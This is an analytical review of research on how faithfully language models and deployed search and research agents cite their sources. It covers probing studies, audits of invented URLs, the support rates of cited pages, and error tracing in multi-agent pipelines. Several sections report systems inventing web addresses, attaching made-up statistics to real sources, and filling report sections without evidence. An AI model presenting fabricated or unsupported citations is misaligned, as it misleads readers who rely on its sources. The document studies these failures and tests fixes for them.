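Long and colleagues probed CopyPasteLLM to explain why it follows the context more than the models it started from. Their probe runs a model on the same question with and without the context. At each step of the answer with context, it checks the model's most probable next tokens, skipping function words such as "of". A token that appears in the context counts as contextual, while one that appears only in the answer without context counts as parametric. The probe excludes tokens that belong to text shared by the context and the answer generated without it.

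Suppose the model answers without the passages that Drug A lowers pressure by 15 mmHg, but the figure in the passages is 9 mmHg. When the model answers with the passages, "9" would count as contextual and "15" as parametric. "Pressure" would count as neither, because it appears in both the passages and the answer written without them.

Long and colleagues then combine the strength and number of these tokens at each position in the answer:

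$$\text{power} = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i^2\right)\sqrt{n}$$

Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the model's score for a token, and *n* is the number of answers that have a token of that kind at that position. Both CopyPasteLLM and the original models relied more on contextual tokens than on parametric ones. CopyPasteLLM had more contextual power and less parametric power than the original models, and its contextual power peaked earlier in the answer.

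Some of this follows from the definition, because a model that has learned to copy will have more context tokens among its likely next words, and the formula gives extra weight to their number. If twice as many answers have a context token of the same strength, the power rises by a factor of 2√2, or about 2.8.

Long and colleagues reduced the model's internal vectors to two dimensions and plotted them. The vectors for contextual tokens lay in nearly the same region before and after training, while those for parametric tokens had moved. The researchers infer that training reduced the model's confidence in parametric knowledge without changing how it handles the context.

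This is plausible, and it fits CopyPasteLLM's high accuracy when it had to answer with a single letter and so couldn't copy. But the plots show only that the vectors differ. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort distances, and a shift in position doesn't show lower confidence. The two models' answers without context may also have contained different words, in which case the plots would compare different parametric tokens. A better test would be to insert CopyPasteLLM's altered vectors into the original model and see whether they make it follow the context.

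### Does copying keep attention on the context?

Long and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They split the output of attention at step *t* into two parts:

$$\mathbf{h}_t = \underbrace{\sum_{j \in C} \alpha_{t,j}\mathbf{v}_j}_{\text{contextual}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k \in y_{<t}} \alpha_{t,k}\mathbf{v}_k}_{\text{“parametric”}}$$

*C* is the context, *y*<sub><t</sub> is the answer so far, α is the weight on each token, and **v** is the information that the head takes from that token. On this account, copying one token leads induction heads to the next token of the source. As copying increases, the total weight on the context should therefore approach 1, leaving none for parametric knowledge.

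The first step is reasonable, since induction heads do continue copied sequences. But the label "parametric" is wrong for the second sum. If the model has already copied "9 mmHg" into its answer, attention to those words still draws on information from the context. The equation also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which hold much of the parametric knowledge. Even if every head attended only to the passages, a later feed-forward layer could still push the model toward a figure memorized in training instead of the 9.

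Evidence from other researchers doesn't fit well either. Sun and colleagues found that the model usually attended to the relevant text even when it hallucinated, so more attention wouldn't necessarily have helped. *FACTUM* found that correct citations were associated with more attention to the first token of the input, which neither sum includes.

Long and colleagues also argue that copying reduces the risk of hallucination by lowering entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. In their account, entropy must fall because copying restricts the model to words in the context.

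Entropy needn't fall when we restrict a model to words in the passages. Suppose the model gives "reduced" a probability of 0.9, and "lowered" and "pressure" 0.05 each. The entropy is about 0.39. If we rule out "reduced" because it isn't in the passages, the other two rise to 0.5 each, and entropy increases to about 0.69.

Low entropy also doesn't make the remaining words correct. "Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 12 mmHg at 9 weeks" uses only words and numbers from passage [1], and a model could write it with complete confidence. Restricting the model to words in the passages would prevent a figure of 15 mmHg, which appears in neither. This helps explain why copying reduces fabrications, but not why it would prevent distortions or false associations.

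Long and colleagues leave the roles of particular attention heads and feed-forward layers to future work, so they haven't tested this explanation directly.

### Would a larger model work the same way?

The experiments on hallucination and citation in this section used open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the systems most people use. Van Dort and Heuss also mainly studied short questions with a single fact as the answer, although Dassen and colleagues used long reports.

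Dassen and colleagues report that the pattern changes even between 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the smaller model, correct citations were associated with attention and feed-forward changes that pointed in similar directions. In the larger one, they report a shift toward changes that contribute different information, but only one of their three classifiers for that model showed it. That classifier had the highest ROC-AUC by a margin of just 0.737 to 0.736, and the next best showed the same pattern as the smaller model. This is weak evidence that the mechanism changes with size, though results from two small models can't establish that it stays the same either.

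Researchers can run these experiments only on models whose internal values they can record and change. DeepSeek-V3, which Long and colleagues used for their copying prompts, is open and far larger than the models studied here, so it would be a natural choice for repeating the patching experiment.

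## How reliable are citations in deployed systems?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave the model a fixed set of passages. A deployed search engine or research agent (a system that runs many searches and writes a long cited report) finds its own pages on the open web, so its citations can fail in more ways. Suppose it writes that Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg and adds a link. The link may be dead because the page was removed or never existed. It may lead to a page on another subject, such as the drug's manufacturer. Or it may lead to a page about the right trial that doesn't mention 9 mmHg. This last failure is the hardest to notice, because a reader who glances at the page will see the right drug and the right trial.

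*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), an early audit, found that citations fully supported 51.5% of generated sentences (roughly, citation recall) and that 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (roughly, citation precision).

### Invented web addresses

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether cited pages exist. They took ten systems' answers to a set of 100 research questions and requested every web address in them. When an address failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, they counted the page as stale. If it had none, they counted the address as hallucinated, meaning that it probably never existed. These are the results for five of the systems:

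| System | Addresses | Failed | No archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The rate of invented addresses ranged from 3% to 13%, with the extremes in the first and last rows. Rao and colleagues also report that research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for models that only search. But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models. The agents' higher overall rate therefore mostly reflects Gemini's agent.

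None of the dead links from GPT-4o or three other OpenAI search models had an archived copy. That would make sense if the models were making up plausible URLs instead of copying them from search results, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that they were.

A URL with no archived copy may still be real, because the archive is incomplete. Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented URLs lower bounds, but counting real, unarchived pages as invented would raise those rates.

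They also tested three models, two of them newer, on questions from 32 academic and professional fields. The share of dead addresses was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude, the share ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare.

This failure is fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a small program, urlhealth, that checks whether a web address is live, dead or probably invented. The models could then replace bad addresses before finishing their answers. On 435 questions, the share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude.

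The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked it. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of these in a real browser and found that 11% were dead, which would add 1 or 2 percentage points to the final rates. The model also has to act on the program's warnings. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were still bad.

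For future work, Rao and colleagues suggest a stricter solution in which a system can output only URLs it has visited. This resembles the decoding constraint for exact quotations and has a similar limit, because a real URL can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

### Working links that don't support the claim

Onweller and colleagues tested for all three failures. They had 14 models use web search to answer research questions from a pool of 130, then retrieved each cited page. An LLM judge decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The paper calls the support test "Fact Check", but the test doesn't establish whether the page itself is right.

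| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the commercial models, nearly every link worked and at least four in five cited pages were relevant, but the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 39% to 77% across models. Newer models aren't reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than its predecessor. Developers have released several models since this test, so it doesn't measure how current ones perform.

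The support scores may be a little too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also assigned it to all the uncited sentences before it. If the citation was only for the last sentence, the model would lose points for the others.

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that an agent could make. The cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims with 2 calls, 46% with 10, and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell less, from 80% to 58%. The average drop was 42 percentage points, while the scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92%.

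They attribute the decline to information overload. That is plausible, but an agent that searches 150 times probably also writes a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The exact size of the decline is also uncertain, because the scores for 2 calls may come from very few citations (11 out of 14 would give GPT-5.4's 78.6%).

Models also seem to cite more accurately when they read more of each source. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested a model small enough to run on a laptop. The cited papers supported 45% of its claims when it saw 400 characters of each paper its search found, and 58% when it saw 1,500. It cited about 40% of the expected papers in both cases, because the search had missed most of the others. An answer's citations can therefore support its claims well even when the answer leaves out much of the evidence.

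Some agents rely on the short extracts in search results without opening the page. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among agent errors. It also describes agents that fill in a required part of a report from parametric knowledge when they lack evidence for it.

### Where do errors enter a research agent?

Many research agents consist of several language-model agents that pass text to one another. A searcher extracts or summarizes web pages, a researcher turns that material into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. If the report on Drug A wrongly claims that "rash was common", the orchestrator may have exaggerated a correct note or repeated a researcher's exaggeration.

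In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell these cases apart. They compare each agent's output only with the input it received. If the input doesn't support a sentence, the agent has hallucinated. If it does, they check whether the agent relied on uncited material, dropped the citations or kept too few of them. To trace an error in the final report, they start at the orchestrator and work backwards until they find an agent that made a mistake.

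They applied this method to three open-source systems on 20 research questions, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. In a check on 50 sentences, its verdict exactly matched the human one 76% of the time. The table gives the share of each agent's sampled output that contained a mistake:

| Agent | AI-Q (Nvidia) | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, exact extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
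| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, which writes chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Copied text had far fewer mistakes than paraphrased text in AI-Q, but not in MS-Agent, whose summaries had fewer mistakes than its exact extracts. MS-Agent's searcher summarizes one page at a time, while AI-Q's summarizes all the results of a search together, so combining sources seems to be the harder task. The tests also differed, since an extract only had to keep enough context for its source to support it, whereas a summary had to carry the right citations as well.

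Citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them in AI-Q's final reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator, although AI-Q's researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. This is partly because many of the researcher's notes never reach the report, and partly because the tracing stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the tracing attributes the error to the orchestrator.

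About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were lost or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Hirsch and colleagues think the difference arises because TrajectoryKit runs a small model at every stage, but they didn't test TrajectoryKit with a stronger model.

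They also tested two simple repairs to AI-Q on 50 questions. Replacing the researcher's notes with exact extracts raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. Neither repair noticeably changed the quality of the reports. The gains in recall are promising but uncertain, because they are only slightly larger than the standard errors of about 4 points.

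### Three audits of the same product

Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, show how much a score depends on the method. Three audits from 2026 give very different rates of support:

| Audit | Questions | Unit | Judge | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Trending searches, March and April | 98,020 single claims | Grok 4.1 Fast | 89% |
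| Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* | Difficult factual questions | 4,876 claims | HallOumi++ | 67% |
| Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?* | Health questions, September | 12,175 cited statements | HallOumi | 47% |

These figures don't show that AI Overviews got worse between March and September, because the questions and the scoring units differ. The health questions were unusually long, averaging 44 words, and scoring whole statements is stricter than scoring the single claims within them.

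In Webb's own data, the result depends on whether one counts claims or whole overviews. Although 67% of claims had support, only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported, because one unsupported claim fails the whole overview. Oumi, which sells tools for building models like its judge, carried out the analysis for the *New York Times*.

The measured support rate also depends on the judge. In a sample of 100 statements from Agnoli and colleagues' study, human coders found 67% supported, while the HallOumi model classified only 54% as supported. Correcting for this difference raised the study's overall estimate of the share of supported statements from 47.1% to 56.7%, with a confidence interval from 45% to 69%.

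Auditors also can't read some of the cited pages. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, describes an audit in which 27.1% of the cited addresses were inaccessible, removed or not text. Agnoli and colleagues set aside 2,618 statements because at least one cited page was unreadable and the others didn't support the statement. Counting these as unsupported would lower their uncorrected rate from 47% to 39%, and counting them as supported would raise it to 56%. Webb kept only overviews where the exact linked text was available. Hirsch and colleagues avoided the problem by using the text the agents had saved.

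The calculation can also omit uncited statements. Agnoli and colleagues found 4,996 factual statements with no citation. Counting these as failures, as ALCE's definition of recall does, would make the uncorrected rate 33%.

Comparisons within one audit are safer but still need care. Webb compared overviews for the same 158 questions from late 2025 and early 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The share of all overviews that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were correct and contained at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but those shares would be about 42% and 60%. Google replied that the study had "serious holes".

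The quality of an answer and the quality of its citations can evidently vary independently. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health overviews against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between an overview's grade and how well the cited pages supported its text. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. Gemini may have answered largely from parametric knowledge and found citations afterwards, but the researchers say their data can't distinguish this from other explanations.

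### News answers

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, including the BBC. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news, and journalists, rather than a classifier, judged the answers.

Of about 3,000 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue, which the EBU and BBC define as something that could materially mislead the user. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds*, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had factual inaccuracies. These are percentages of answers, so they can't be compared with the percentages of unsupported claims in the other audits.

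The EBU and BBC report that the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in an earlier BBC test to 37% in the BBC's results from the later study. This is better evidence of progress than any comparison between different auditors' scores.

### Do any products guarantee exact quotations?

Some products now link a claim to an exact passage. Onweller and colleagues describe Anthropic's Citations API, a feature for developers, as returning references that locate the cited text in the source document down to the character. Software can then copy the passage from the document, so the quotation is exact even if the model would have reproduced it incorrectly.

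An exact location shows only where the quoted words appear. Those words may not support the claim beside them, and the model may not have relied on them when it wrote the claim. The first problem occurs in AI Overviews, where many links point to a particular fragment of a page. Webb checked claims against those fragments and found that a third of the claims had no support there. Some of the evidence may have been elsewhere on the page, but a reader who followed the link would have had to look for it.
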